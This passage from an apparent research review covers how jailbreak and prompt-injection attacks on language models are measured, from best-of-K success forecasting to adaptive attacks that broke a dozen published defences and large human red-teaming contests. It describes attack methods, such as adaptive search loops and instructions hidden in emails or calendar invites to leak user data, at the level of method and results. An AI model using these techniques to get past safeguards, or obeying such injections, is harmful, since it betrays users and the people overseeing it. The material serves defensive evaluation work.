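where the fitted constant $\alpha$ describes how the goals are distributed near zero. For example, if 60% of goals have given way after 100 attempts and $\alpha$ is 0.3, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is $1-0.4\times 10^{-0.3}$, or about 80%.

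The paper tested its method on 12 combinations of attack, target and judge, using 100 attempts per goal to predict the attack success rate at 1,000. The average error was 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for the simple method. For an attack on GPT-4.1-mini using random text changes, the simple method predicted 77%, the paper's method predicted 89%, and the measured rate was 93%.

The same experiments show why ranking attacks by their success rate on a single attempt is risky. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random text changes did worse on the first attempt than a model trained to write adversarial strings, but had overtaken it by the 15th. After 1,000 attempts, the random changes had a success rate of 93%, compared with 75% for the trained model.

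*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes that the exponent is fixed. Biroli made 10,000 attempts at each of 400 goals on small open models and measured the exponent at different points along the curve. It rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 at several hundred, with no sign of levelling off. Biroli's alternative assumes fewer goals with extremely small success probabilities than a Beta distribution does, so the share of goals with no successful attempt falls at an increasing rate.

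Biroli fitted both versions to a grid of results covering up to 100 random variations of each request, with several hundred responses to each variation, and then forecast the outcome for 10,000 variations with one response each. On two Qwen models, Biroli's version was typically off by a factor of about 1.2 in predicting the share of goals the attack would fail to achieve, while the Beta version was off by a factor of 1.7 on one model and nearly 2 on the other.

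Halder and colleagues (2026) reported that the power law changes to exponential growth at very large numbers of attempts. Biroli attributes this to the limited number of goals in a test. Eventually the hardest goal accounts for most of the remaining failures, and the curve for a single goal is exponential. Biroli supports this explanation by drawing random subsets of the goals and finding that the change came after more attempts in larger subsets.

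Biroli's evidence has some weaknesses. The models had at most 9 billion parameters, and most experiments added noise to the model's internal representation of the request instead of changing the text. Human reviewers also confirmed only 14% of the responses that the main judge flagged as harmful. The forecasts remained accurate when Biroli repeated them with a judge whose flags reviewers confirmed 79% of the time.

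The choice between these models probably doesn't matter much for a forecast that goes ten times beyond the data. At a hundred times, a fixed exponent may well understate the risk, which would fit the low forecasts that Hughes and colleagues got for their most vulnerable models.

### Estimating best-of-K success from stored attempts

A tester who has stored enough responses can calculate best-of-K ASR without forecasting anything. Suppose there are $M$ stored attempts at a goal and $c$ of them succeeded. The probability that a random selection of $K$ attempts includes at least one success is

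$$1-\binom{M-c}{K}\bigg/\binom{M}{K}$$

A tester can estimate the chance that at least one of $K$ attempts at a goal succeeds by dividing the number of ways to choose $K$ failed attempts by the number of ways to choose any $K$ attempts, then subtracting the result from 1. With 100 attempts, two successes and $K=50$, the estimate is 75%, while putting the observed rate of 2% into $1-(1-p)^K$ gives only 64%. The tester then averages the estimates over the goals. Feng and colleagues credit the counting formula to a 2021 paper on code generation by Chen and colleagues. It needs at least $K$ stored attempts per goal, so larger values of $K$ still require a forecast.

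The formula is exact for the stored attempts, but it describes a real attacker only if those attempts differ from one another. Zhang and colleagues found that the attempts from one of their attacks did not. The attack used a fixed template, and they had set the target's temperature to zero with a fixed random seed, so its 100 attempts per goal were effectively one attempt repeated 100 times, apart from tiny variations in how the hardware processed them. Every stored response was genuine, so reading the responses would not have revealed the problem. Zhang and colleagues raised the temperature and reran the whole experiment.

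As a simple check, they now recommend dividing the number of distinct responses for each goal by the number of attempts. After the repair, the median ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00 in their main experiments. They treat a low ratio as a warning rather than proof of an error, because a filter that blocks every request also returns the same refusal each time.

Even attempts that differ may not be independent. Many attacks use the target's last response to write the next prompt, so the chance of success changes from one attempt to the next. The formula assumes a fixed chance of success, so it doesn't describe these attacks. The tester instead has to run the attack several times at the full budget or record when each run first succeeds.

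### Comparing attacks at equal numbers of calls

To compare attacks that work in different ways, testers need a common unit. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses target calls, the number of responses an attack gets from the target. Every attack that works through text makes target calls, whereas only some use a second language model or a judge. Testers can count calls exactly even when a company reveals nothing about its model. Real attackers also face limits on calls, because providers restrict how many requests a user can send and may suspend accounts that keep sending suspicious ones.

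A study by He and colleagues tested 11 attacks on five models, with up to 100 calls per goal, and tracked how the attack success rate (ASR) grew with each call. Refusals and practice runs counted as calls, and an attack on a goal stopped at its first success or after 100 calls.

Which attack was more successful depended on the number of calls allowed. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP, a branching search, achieved 60.5% of goals within five calls, compared with 43.5% for Best-of-N. Within 100 calls, Best-of-N achieved 96.0% and TAP 91.5%.

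Simple attacks did surprisingly well when every attack was allowed the same number of calls to the target. A fixed template that disguises the request as code succeeded on 62% of goals on Llama 3.1 8B with one call. Best-of-N averaged 81.3% across the five models after 100 calls, ahead of six of the seven attacks that use a second language model to write prompts. The seventh, which rewrites the request and places it inside a scenario, averaged 98.7% and needed about four calls per goal. However, it does much of its work before contacting the target and may call the second model many times for each target call. He and colleagues count calls to the second model separately.

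The averages conceal big differences between targets. Best-of-N beat the branching search by more than 30 points on both of OpenAI's open gpt-oss models and lost to it by about 30 points on GPT-4o. He and colleagues also ran some of the attacks on more recent commercial models, with at most 20 calls per goal:

| Attack | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 7% | 2% | 12% |
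| Branching search | 50% | 12% | 43% |
| Rewriting inside a scenario | 31% | 54% | 21% |
| Eight fixed code templates | 33% | 11% | 11% |

Random text changes achieved little here, partly because the budget was smaller. The researchers also used a different judge and different goals from those in the 100-call tests. No attack did best on all three models. The target's temperature was zero in both sets of tests, so Best-of-N had to rely almost entirely on its changes to the request.

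Two attacks that make the same number of calls to the target model can take different amounts of effort. He and colleagues acknowledge that the count leaves out prompt length, the price of using the model, and the hours someone spent writing a good template. Their tests also exclude attacks that build up over several turns of conversation. Still, a curve of attack success rate against calls is easy to publish, and it lets readers compare attacks at whatever number of calls they care about.

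### Does a successful jailbreak work again?

Best-of-K ASR counts a goal as achieved after one success, even if that success was luck. Hughes and colleagues took prompts that had already produced a harmful response and resent each one 100 times. At a temperature of 1, the successful text prompts worked again only about 30% of the time. An attack that stops at its first success tends to find prompts that worked by chance, so most of the prompts Best-of-N finds are not reliable enough for the attacker to pass on to others.

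Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), of the chip company Qualcomm, propose a stricter measure that counts a jailbreak as successful only if it works $k$ times in a row. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of this is $p^k$. For a prompt that works 30% of the time, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 97%, while the chance that all ten succeed is about 0.0006%.

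One study tested four attacks on five open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one lowered the attack success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points. For an attack that uses a second model to refine its prompts, the rate fell from 96% to 80%. The ranking of the attacks by success rate stayed the same.

The judge caused this drop, rather than any inconsistency in the targets. The drop disappeared when Monteuuis and colleagues set the judge's temperature to zero, so that it always gave the same verdict on the same response. Their result is good evidence that a judge whose verdicts vary randomly inflates single-verdict scores. The test by Hughes and colleagues is better evidence of whether the target itself would comply again. Some of the Qualcomm comparisons also used only ten prompts, so one changed verdict could move the ASR by ten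 percentage points.

An attacker can find more dependable jailbreaks by selecting prompts that work repeatedly. When Monteuuis and colleagues made the attacks keep only prompts that had passed ten times in a row during the search, the attack success rate (ASR) on the ten-verdict test rose by 12 to 30 points.

Setting a target model's temperature to zero doesn't always make its behaviour repeatable. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts to two commercial models ten times each at that setting. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave identical answers 98.5% of the time, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so only 58.5% of the time. A tester who sends each goal once to a model like Sonnet 4.6 may get a different score the next day, even if the model and test stay the same.

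How much repeatability matters depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who needs a single document can stop at the first success, so best-of-K ASR fits that case well. Someone who needs help with 20 steps in a row, each with a 30% chance of compliance, would almost never get through in one pass. But if they can retry each step, they need only about 67 attempts in total on average. An unreliable jailbreak mostly just slows such an attacker down, unless the provider notices the failures and closes the account first.

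## Why do defences that stop known attacks fail against attacks adapted to them?

An attacker with many attempts does not have to spend them on the prompts that a defence's developers tested. For a given goal, let $W$ be the set of all prompts that would get it answered if there were no defence, $B$ the set of prompts the defence blocks, and $A_0$ a list of known attacks. A defence with a perfect score on the list satisfies

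$$A_0\cap W\subseteq B$$

but a robust defence has to satisfy $W\subseteq B$. It has to block every prompt that would have worked, including those nobody has written yet. The developers cannot simply enlarge $B$, because ordinary users' prompts have to stay outside it.

Attackers can also exploit small gaps in a filter by trying repeatedly. If a filter blocks 98% of the rewordings that would otherwise work, an attacker who tries 100 independent ones will probably get at least one through.

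Developers mostly work out what to block from examples. A filter trained on known jailbreaks learns whatever features separate those prompts from harmless ones, and these may have more to do with style than with the harmful request. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure of several prompt injection defences to this problem. The defences judge a text by its own features, so the attacker, who writes the text, can keep the aim of an injection and change its wording until the defence no longer recognises it. For example, a filter that has learned to look for commands may miss an instruction written as a description.

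Nasr and colleagues found that many of the injections that got past filters looked harmless out of context. A filter strict enough to catch them would also have blocked a lot of legitimate text.

Training on more attacks gives limited protection if the attacks are too similar. He, Wang and colleagues used an automated attacker to generate extra training examples for a small model, Qwen3-4B. The attacker soon settled on two successful templates and kept producing variations of them. Training on these examples cut the average success rate of fixed attacks not included in the training from 33.3% to 19.6%, but the rate for one family of these attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. A search adapted to the newly trained model still succeeded in 40% of cases, down from 57.5%.

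### The adaptive loop

Nasr and colleagues describe adaptive attacks as a loop with four steps. The attacker proposes candidate prompts, scores how well each one works against the defended system, selects the most promising, and updates the method for producing the next batch. A static test runs only the first two steps, once, using prompts written for another target.

Nasr and colleagues built a version of this loop for each of four families of attack. The gradient-based attack uses the model's internals to work out which changes to the text would help. The reinforcement-learning attack trains an attacker model by rewarding prompts that come closer to success. The search attack keeps a pool of candidates and has a language model rewrite the better ones, with up to 800 queries per scenario. A second model grades each result from 1 to 10, because recording only success or failure wouldn't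 show which failures came close. The fourth family is human attackers, whom they recruited through a competition.

An adaptive test can still be weak. JBShield, a published defence, reads the model's internal activations for two signals, one associated with harmful content and one with jailbreaks, and flags a prompt only when both are high. An attacker therefore has to push only one signal below its threshold. JBShield's developers tested it on Llama 3 8B against an attack they had modified to weaken the harmful-content signal, and reported a 0% attack success rate. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) targeted the same weakness with a stronger attack, a search that pushed one signal below its threshold while also suppressing the model's tendency to refuse. Its success rate averaged 46.2% across five configurations, and recalibrating the detector with more examples didn't stop it.

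### The precedent from image classifiers

Defences in image recognition had already failed in this way. An adversarial example is an image with small changes, often too small for a person to notice, that cause a classifier to mislabel it. Many groups published defences that did well in their own tests, and other researchers regularly broke them with variants of simple attacks. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed in 2018 that some defences only appeared robust because they obscured the gradients that standard attacks follow. The classifier still made the same mistakes, but those attacks could no longer find them. Tramèr and colleagues broke more published defences in 2020 by designing an attack for each one.

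Training against fixed or weak attacks also failed for image models. According to Nasr and colleagues, adversarial training gave meaningful robustness only when it searched for new attacks on the model throughout training, and then only against the type of attack used in that search.

Short programs that needed little compute broke image-classifier defences more reliably than people could, so researchers were able to assemble a standard suite of them, AutoAttack. Nobody has an equally reliable program for language models, where the attacker has to choose among discrete words and a small change can have a large and unpredictable effect. Nasr and colleagues think this is why developers of language-model defences went back to testing with fixed lists of prompts, or with generic attacks on small budgets. They also think testing in the field is now worse than it was for image classifiers a decade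 ago.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, reported adaptive attacks on 12 defences. Most of the papers proposing these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The researchers checked the successes by hand.

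Three of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted instructions from outside data, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside data, and RPO adds text optimised to prevent harmful answers. Another three, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign, train the model on examples of attacks. Four are filters that classify text as safe or unsafe: Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.

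The last two defences rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while it reads the outside data, and treats a failure to repeat the key as evidence that the data contain instructions. MELON runs an agent a second time with a harmless substitute task. If the agent takes the same actions in both runs, those actions probably came from the data and not from the user.

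Of the twelve defences, only RPO and Circuit Breakers are mainly jailbreak defences. On HarmBench, the reinforcement-learning attack succeeded on 98% of goals against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers, and a gradient-based attack succeeded on 96% against RPO. The other ten defences were tested against prompt injection. Against StruQ, the attacker made the model produce a chosen phrase in every case tried. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker switched the model to a different task, which it performed with more than 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

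For the remaining defences, Nasr and colleagues used 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a simulated environment in which an AI agent handles office, travel and chat tools. The table compares their search attack with one fixed template that comes with AgentDojo. MetaSecAlign appears as a column because it is a specially trained model, and the researchers could add the other defences to it.

| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static → adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, static → adaptive | MetaSecAlign 70B, static → adaptive |
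|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% | 5% → 96% |
| Spotlighting | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% | 1% → 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% | 4% → 99% |
| Protect AI | 15% → 90% | 0% → 81% | 6% → 94% |
| PromptGuard | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% | 4% → 95% |
| Model Armor | 28% → 90% | 0% → 56% | 4% → 82% |
| MELON | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% | 0% → 84% |
| PIGuard | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% | 0% → 64% |

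MetaSecAlign's developers had reported that static attacks succeeded 2% of the time, compared with 5% in this rerun. Adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time. The GPT-5 Mini results are probably the clearest warning about static tests. The fixed template never worked on that model, even with no defence, so a developer who relied on it would have given any defence a perfect score. The search attack succeeded in 75% of the same scenarios.

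PIGuard resisted attacks best on Gemini, where they still succeeded 71% of the time, but it also reduced the share of legitimate tasks Gemini completed from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the filters would stay as resistant if they were tuned to keep false alarms at an acceptable level.

They also warn against comparing rates between defences, because they largely followed each original paper's test and chose whichever attack seemed most promising. Comparisons within the table are safer, but each result comes from one search per scenario, and the search varied a lot between runs. Spotlighting's lower rate on GPT-5 Mini (47%, compared with 75% for the model alone) might reflect some real protection or be partly luck.

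### Gemini and other recent tests

Developers can run the same kind of test before releasing a model. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind did this with its own models. In the main scenarios, an attacker hides instructions in an email or calendar invitation, and the attack succeeds if Gemini sends the user's private information to the attacker. The attacker doesn't know what the user has said to Gemini, so one injection has to work across many conversations. The researchers therefore scored each injection on conversations they had not used to develop it.

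Shi and colleagues first collected injections that worked on Gemini 2.0, then trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks from their automated system. On a set of 1,799 prompts built from the old injections, the success rate fell from 92% on Gemini 2.0 to 18% on Gemini 2.5. When they let the attacks adapt to Gemini 2.5, a branching search still succeeded in 94.6% of conversations in the calendar scenario. The 18% and 94.6% come from different sets of scenarios, so the difference between them does not exactly measure the effect of adaptation. They nevertheless concluded that, without the adaptive test, they would have overestimated the new model's robustness.

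The training did help. The branching search's success rate fell from 99.8% to 53.6% in the email scenario, and that of an attack that adds random-looking text fell from 98.6% to zero in the calendar scenario. The training data had included the email tool but not the calendar tool, which might explain why the branching search's success rate fell so little in the calendar scenario. But the success rate of another attack, in which one model criticises another's attempts, fell more in the calendar scenario than in the email one, so the pattern isn't consistent.

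Adaptive attacks are not always stronger than attacks developed without the defence in place. Shi and colleagues also tried three adaptive attacks on each of eight defences for Gemini 2.0. In eight of the 24 combinations, the adaptive attack did worse than injections developed on the undefended model. They suspect the same problem that misled image researchers, in which a defence makes the attacker's search less effective without removing the weakness. A tester should run both kinds of attack and use the result of whichever succeeds more often.

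A June 2026 study by He, Wang and colleagues tested seven defences on Qwen3-4B. The table gives the success rates of the strongest static attack and the strongest adaptive attack against each defence.

| Defence | Strongest static attack | Strongest adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 57.5% |
| Spotlighting | 45.7% | 52.5% |
| DataSentinel | 33.6% | 50.0% |
| PromptGuard | 31.2% | 57.5% |
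| Prompt Sandwiching | 25.5% | 27.5% |
| MELON | 6.0% | 30.0% |
| PIGuard | 5.7% | 50.0% |
| MetaSecAlign | 4.5% | 25.0% |

The three defences that performed best in the static test had some of the largest increases. PIGuard rose from 5.7% to 50%, and its average over all six adaptive attacks was no better than having no defence (33.8% compared with 32.1%).

Some of the increase may come from the choice of cases. The static tests used 420 cases, while the adaptive tests used only 40, which the researchers picked because the undefended model was vulnerable to them. The undefended model's rate rose by 11 points between the two tests, which reflects both the selection and the stronger attacks. PIGuard's rate rose by 44 points, so selection is unlikely to be the main reason.

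*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result for jailbreaks on a recent model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, protected by Meta's Llama Guard 3 filter. Attack prompts written in advance for HarmBench succeeded 25.6% of the time with no defence and 8.2% with the filter. An automated attack that refined its prompts against the filtered system succeeded 97.9% of the time, compared with 98% when there was no filter.

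### How much of the gap comes from adapting?

Most of these comparisons change several things at once. In the AgentDojo results from Nasr and colleagues, for example, the static attack uses one template, while the adaptive attack can make up to 800 queries. Some of the difference would appear even if the attacker learned nothing from the responses.

Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) tried to separate these effects in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*. They ran 300 HarmBench prompts once each on two small open models, then gave an attacker model up to ten attempts at each goal, with each response available to it before it wrote the next prompt. They tested Spotlighting, a self-reminder that adds a note about the model's safety obligations, and a layered defence that combines both with a check on the response.

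| Defence | Qwen2.5 7B, fixed prompts | Qwen2.5 7B, ten attempts | Llama 3.1 8B, fixed prompts | Llama 3.1 8B, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

They then repeated part of the Qwen experiment with the responses hidden, so the attacker knew only that each attempt had failed. With no defence, fixed prompts succeeded on 33 of 100 goals, ten attempts without the responses succeeded on 70, and ten attempts with the responses succeeded on 72. For the layered defence, the figures were 11, 41 and 48. Most of the increase therefore came from trying varied prompts, and the extra benefit of reading the responses was too small to distinguish from chance.

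Feedback may still be useful in other settings, because the attacker here was a small model with only ten attempts, and refusals may not have contained much useful information. But the result suggests that a developer cannot rely on uninformative refusals for protection. It also means that a static test can mislead even when the real attackers are not very sophisticated. On Llama, the self-reminder and Spotlighting looked about equally good against fixed prompts, but after ten attempts Spotlighting had failed on nearly twice as many goals as the self-reminder.

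The choice of attack goal can matter as much as adaptation. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) retested StruQ and a related defence, SecAlign. Their developers had reported attack success scores of 0.04 for StruQ and 0 for SecAlign (on a scale from 0 to 1) under a gradient-based attack, in tests that mostly used a single injected phrase. With more varied injected tasks, the same kind of attack scored 0.80 against StruQ and 0.24 against SecAlign on one benchmark. Adapting the attack to the defences' design raised the scores to 1.00 and 0.46. Most of StruQ's failure therefore appeared without adaptation, once the test covered more than one phrase.

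Jia and colleagues also found a case where adaptation didn't help. A handwritten attack scored 0.06 against SecAlign in its usual form and 0.04 when adapted, perhaps because the adapted version was about twice as long and the model had trouble following it. Adaptation did help against Attention Tracker, a detector that looks for shifts in the model's attention. The detector caught every ordinary handwritten injection on one benchmark but missed 66% of those that a search had optimised to evade it. When the search could also reword the injected instruction, the detector missed 96%.

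### Are these attackers realistic?

Critics could reasonably object that few real attackers have this much computing power, feedback or knowledge of the defence. Nasr and colleagues reply that they were asking whether a defence can be broken, not how much effort that takes. They assume that the attacker knows how the system works, a convention in security research that goes back to Kerckhoffs in 1883.

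This is a good answer if developers have claimed that their defence is robust, because one working attack refutes that claim however much effort the attack took. It is a weaker answer for a company deciding whether a filter is worth installing. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters can block unsophisticated attackers, and a 90% success rate after a long search doesn't show how many people would have given up earlier.

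The objection about computing power seems weak for most of the prompt injection results. When the search attack succeeded, it needed a median of 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and defence. These medians exclude the scenarios where it failed, but progress usually stopped after 100 to 200 queries, well short of the limit. Shi and colleagues estimate that a highly successful injection against an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash costs less than $10. Bayoumi and colleagues ran their attacks on one consumer graphics card, using a laptop for the judging, and took about four minutes per goal.

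The objection that real attackers are weaker than the ones tested has more force for the two jailbreak defences that Nasr and colleagues broke. Their reinforcement-learning attack made at least 160 attempts per goal, used an attacker model that had no safety training and is not publicly available, and relied on the probabilities the target gave to particular words. Most users of a commercial chatbot have none of these advantages. The results from Le and colleagues and Bayoumi and colleagues are better evidence about ordinary jailbreakers, since their attackers saw only text.

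The filter tests can also fairly be criticised for giving the attacker too much feedback. Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker each filter's confidence score, which a company could keep private. But He, Wang and colleagues let the attacker see only how the agent behaved and whether the attack had worked, with at most 260 queries per case, and PIGuard still failed in half of the cases under one attack. The hidden-response experiment also suggests that attacks can succeed with limited feedback, at least for small models.

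On Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack succeeded against the MELON defence 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defence, and 95% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of the paper and code. Secrecy would therefore have helped a little, but only until someone worked out what the defence was, and developers who publish their methods don't have that protection.

These tests leave out much of what surrounds a deployed model, which is a better reason for doubt. Shi and colleagues did not simulate query limits or monitoring for suspicious behaviour, and they note that the public version of Gemini has further safeguards. A real attacker could avoid attention by practising on a different system, but attacks that work there may fail on the target. In the study by Bayoumi and colleagues, only 7% of the attacks that beat a defended Qwen model also worked when replayed once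 on Llama with the same defence. An attacker may therefore have to make most of the attempts on the real target, where the provider could notice them.

### Defences that have held up so far

Several newer defences did well in adaptive tests run by their own developers. He, Wang and colleagues built RETA around the weakness they had identified. An attacker can reword an injection but cannot change the user's request, so they trained the agent to check before each action whether it follows from that request. They also rewarded the attacker that generated their training examples for finding new strategies, so that it would not keep repeating a few templates. None of six adaptive attacks succeeded more than 7.5% of the time against RETA on Qwen3-4B, and the average success rate was 2.9%.

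Three successes in 40 cases (7.5%) are compatible with a true rate of up to about 20%. The attacks may also have been weaker than those of Nasr and colleagues. The strongest one used the same general search method but with 200 queries instead of 800, and it reached only 25% against MetaSecAlign, compared with 96% in the earlier study. The models and scenarios differed as well, and a small model may be unable to carry out an injected task. Still, the comparison suggests that the result of an adaptive test depends heavily on the strength of the attacker.

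Le and colleagues tried a defence that learns while it is in use. After each conversation, a judge model looks for harmful results, and the system turns any it finds into written rules that the agent can consult later. On DeepSeek V4 Flash, the defence cut the success rate of the attack that had defeated Llama Guard 3 from 98% to 17.8%, and of another adaptive attack from 50% to 7.8%. On Kimi K3, which was harder to attack to begin with, the rates fell less, from 19.4% to 10.4% and from 28.1% to 10.5%. Both attacks were general methods from earlier papers.

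Derya and Sunar also proposed a replacement for JBShield that compares the model's internal signs of refusal across several layers with those for normal prompts. To beat it, an attacker has to suppress refusal while keeping those signs looking normal, and these aims conflict. Their best attack, which used full knowledge of the defence and access to the model's internals, succeeded 7% of the time and needed 13 times as much computation. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) and *SelfGrader* (2026) also report good results under adaptive attack.

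However, JBShield had reported the same kind of success, and the people who design a defence may not think of the attack that breaks it. Until other researchers have seriously tried to break these newer defences, their low rates are promising but weak evidence.

Combining defences can also help. Shi and colleagues placed a warning after the outside data, telling Gemini not to reveal private information. In the calendar scenario, the adaptive branching search succeeded 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 with the warning, 94.6% against the specially trained Gemini 2.5 without it, and 6.2% against Gemini 2.5 with it. Such a blunt warning has a drawback, because users sometimes want an assistant to share their information with someone they trust. In the layered defence of Bayoumi and colleagues, most of the advantage came from having the model check its own response in a fresh context, where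 the attacker's text could not influence it directly. The whole defence also increased refusals of harmless requests designed to look suspicious, from 9.6% to 19.6% for Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% for Llama.

Some prompt injection defences don't need to recognise attacks. In systems such as CaMeL, the agent plans its actions before it reads any outside data, so an injection cannot add a new action to the plan. Nasr and colleagues left these systems out of their tests because the attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. This design is limited because many useful tasks require an agent to read something before deciding what to do. It also doesn't carry over easily to jailbreaks, because the harmful request comes from the user, whose instructions the plan is supposed to follow.

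## How much does the attacker's skill matter?

Nasr and colleagues compared human attackers with an automated search attack on 29 shared scenarios, each of which combined an AgentDojo task with a particular model and defence. The human attacks came from an online competition in which more than 500 people wrote prompt injections for a share of $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

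The competitors had less information than the search software. They didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence, whereas the software had access to each filter's confidence score. The contest rules were also stricter, because an injection scored only if the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's. The published comparison counts only the attacker's task, for both people and software.

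### How much of the gap comes from the size of the crowd?

The 100% figure is the success rate of all the competitors combined, as if they were one attacker. Many people tried each scenario, though usually fewer than 500, while the search ran only once. The best-of-K formula applies here with people in place of attempts, so a crowd can do very well even if nearly everyone in it fails. If each of 200 people independently had a 2% chance of solving a scenario, the chance that at least one would succeed would be $1-0.98^{200}$, or about 98%.

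Individual competitors did much worse than the crowd. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Even this comparison is imperfect, because people put more effort into some scenarios than others.

Nasr and colleagues expect the search to do much better with several independent runs, because its results varied considerably from run to run. If each run had a 69% chance of success in every scenario, the chance that at least one of four runs succeeds would be 99%. The real gain would be smaller, because the scenarios vary in difficulty.

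They also describe the crowd as more efficient, because the best participant needed as few as 50 queries while the search could use 800. But they count each person's queries separately, and 200 people sending 50 queries each would send 10,000 in total.

Crowd size probably explains most of the difference between 69% and 100%, and there is only weak evidence that a typical competitor was more skilled than the search. The crowd's result still matters to a developer because many people can also attack a public model, and one person's success may be enough to cause harm.

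The share of submissions that succeed is a poor measure of robustness in a contest like this. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions worked in one scenario with no defence, and 23.8% worked with the PromptGuard filter added. The filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers. The contest rewarded short prompts, so people who had found a working injection had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions, which would raise the rate. Nasr and colleagues also note that beginners, or people spamming the submission form, may account for most attempts in an open competition.

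### Human testers in 2024

An earlier study, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), found a larger gap. The researchers, mostly at the data company Scale AI, tested four defences for Llama 3 8B on 240 HarmBench goals. They used experienced testers, most of whom had already worked on at least three leading models before release. Each tester had up to 30 minutes per goal and unlimited conversation turns. If the first tester failed, another could start afresh, with at most three testers per goal.

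On three of the four defences, the testers' success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than the share of goals achieved by at least one of six automated attacks. On the fourth, CYGNET, they succeeded on 70.4% of goals. CYGNET's developers had reported 0% for automated attacks, although Li and colleagues could not rerun those attacks. Successful conversations averaged 13 to 17 minutes, depending on the defence.

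These results don't isolate the effect of human skill. The automated attacks had only one turn, while about 92% of the successful human jailbreaks used more than one. Some of the humans' advantage may have come from the longer conversation, which software can also use, as in the four-turn attacks on DeepSeek-R1. Li and colleagues warn against treating their results as a one-to-one comparison between people and software.

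The study gives more convincing evidence that choosing a defence by its automated test results can leave a developer with the one that does worse against people. CYGNET resisted automated attacks better than RR, the method behind Circuit Breakers, but the human testers broke CYGNET more often.

Automated attacks have improved since then, and Nasr and colleagues broke Circuit Breakers with one in 2025.

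Li and colleagues also tested a model that had "unlearned" hazardous biology. Their testers had no technical background in biosecurity and struggled to succeed within 30 minutes, so the researchers removed the time limit and ended the experiment after a total of 240 hours of work. The testers' success rate was 25.6 percentage points higher than that of all six automated attacks combined, but still lower than their own rate on HarmBench. Li and colleagues suspect that this kind of attack requires knowledge of the field as well as skill at jailbreaking.

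### Large public competitions

Gray Swan AI has since run much larger competitions with support from AISI and several leading labs. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one from March and April 2025, in which people tried to make AI agents break their rules, either by asking directly or by hiding instructions in outside data. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition that allowed only hidden instructions. In most of its scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent also gave the user no sign that anything had gone wrong.

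| | 2025 competition | Competition reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | about 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Models | 22 | 13 |

The success rates are similar mostly by coincidence, because the models, tasks and rules differed. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives an overall rate of 12.7%, nearly four times the figure in the table, because it divides by user sessions instead of attempts.

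In the 2025 competition, participants broke every model on every type of behaviour they targeted. In the later competition, success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants succeeded at least once against Gemini in all 37 main scenarios, and against Opus in 13.

A few people had a disproportionate effect on the results. Dziemian and colleagues grouped successful attacks that were nearly identical and worked in at least three scenarios. Four of the five groups each came entirely from one person. The most widely applicable group worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Without that one participant, several models would probably have looked a little more robust.

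The later competition also provides a rough measure of an attack's strength. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had originally worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. None of those taken from Qwen3 VL, a much weaker target, worked on Opus. Counting successes gives equal weight to an attack that works on Opus and one that works only on Qwen, although the first is much harder to find and far more useful to an attacker.

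An attacker's skill matters most before an attack becomes public, because afterwards less skilled people can use it too. The 2025 competition's organisers collected 4,700 of its best attacks and tried them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. One attack per behaviour succeeded on 20% to 60% of behaviours, depending on the model, and ten per behaviour succeeded on nearly 100% for most models.

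### What bug bounties showed about long effort

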